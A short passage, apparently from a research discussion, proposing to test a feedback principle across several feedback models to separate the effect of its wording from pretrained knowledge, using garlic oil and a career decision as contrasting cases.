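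Running the test with several feedback models would help show how much of any improvement comes from the principle and how much from pretraining. If every model improved, that would suggest that the wording matters, whereas if only the best-informed models improved, that would suggest that the wording mostly prompts them to use knowledge they already had. The effect also depends on the kind of case. The third question might help with garlic oil, where it could prompt a model to recall a well-documented danger, but do nothing for a person deciding whether to leave a job, where the model would have to predict how that person would weigh security against freedom.
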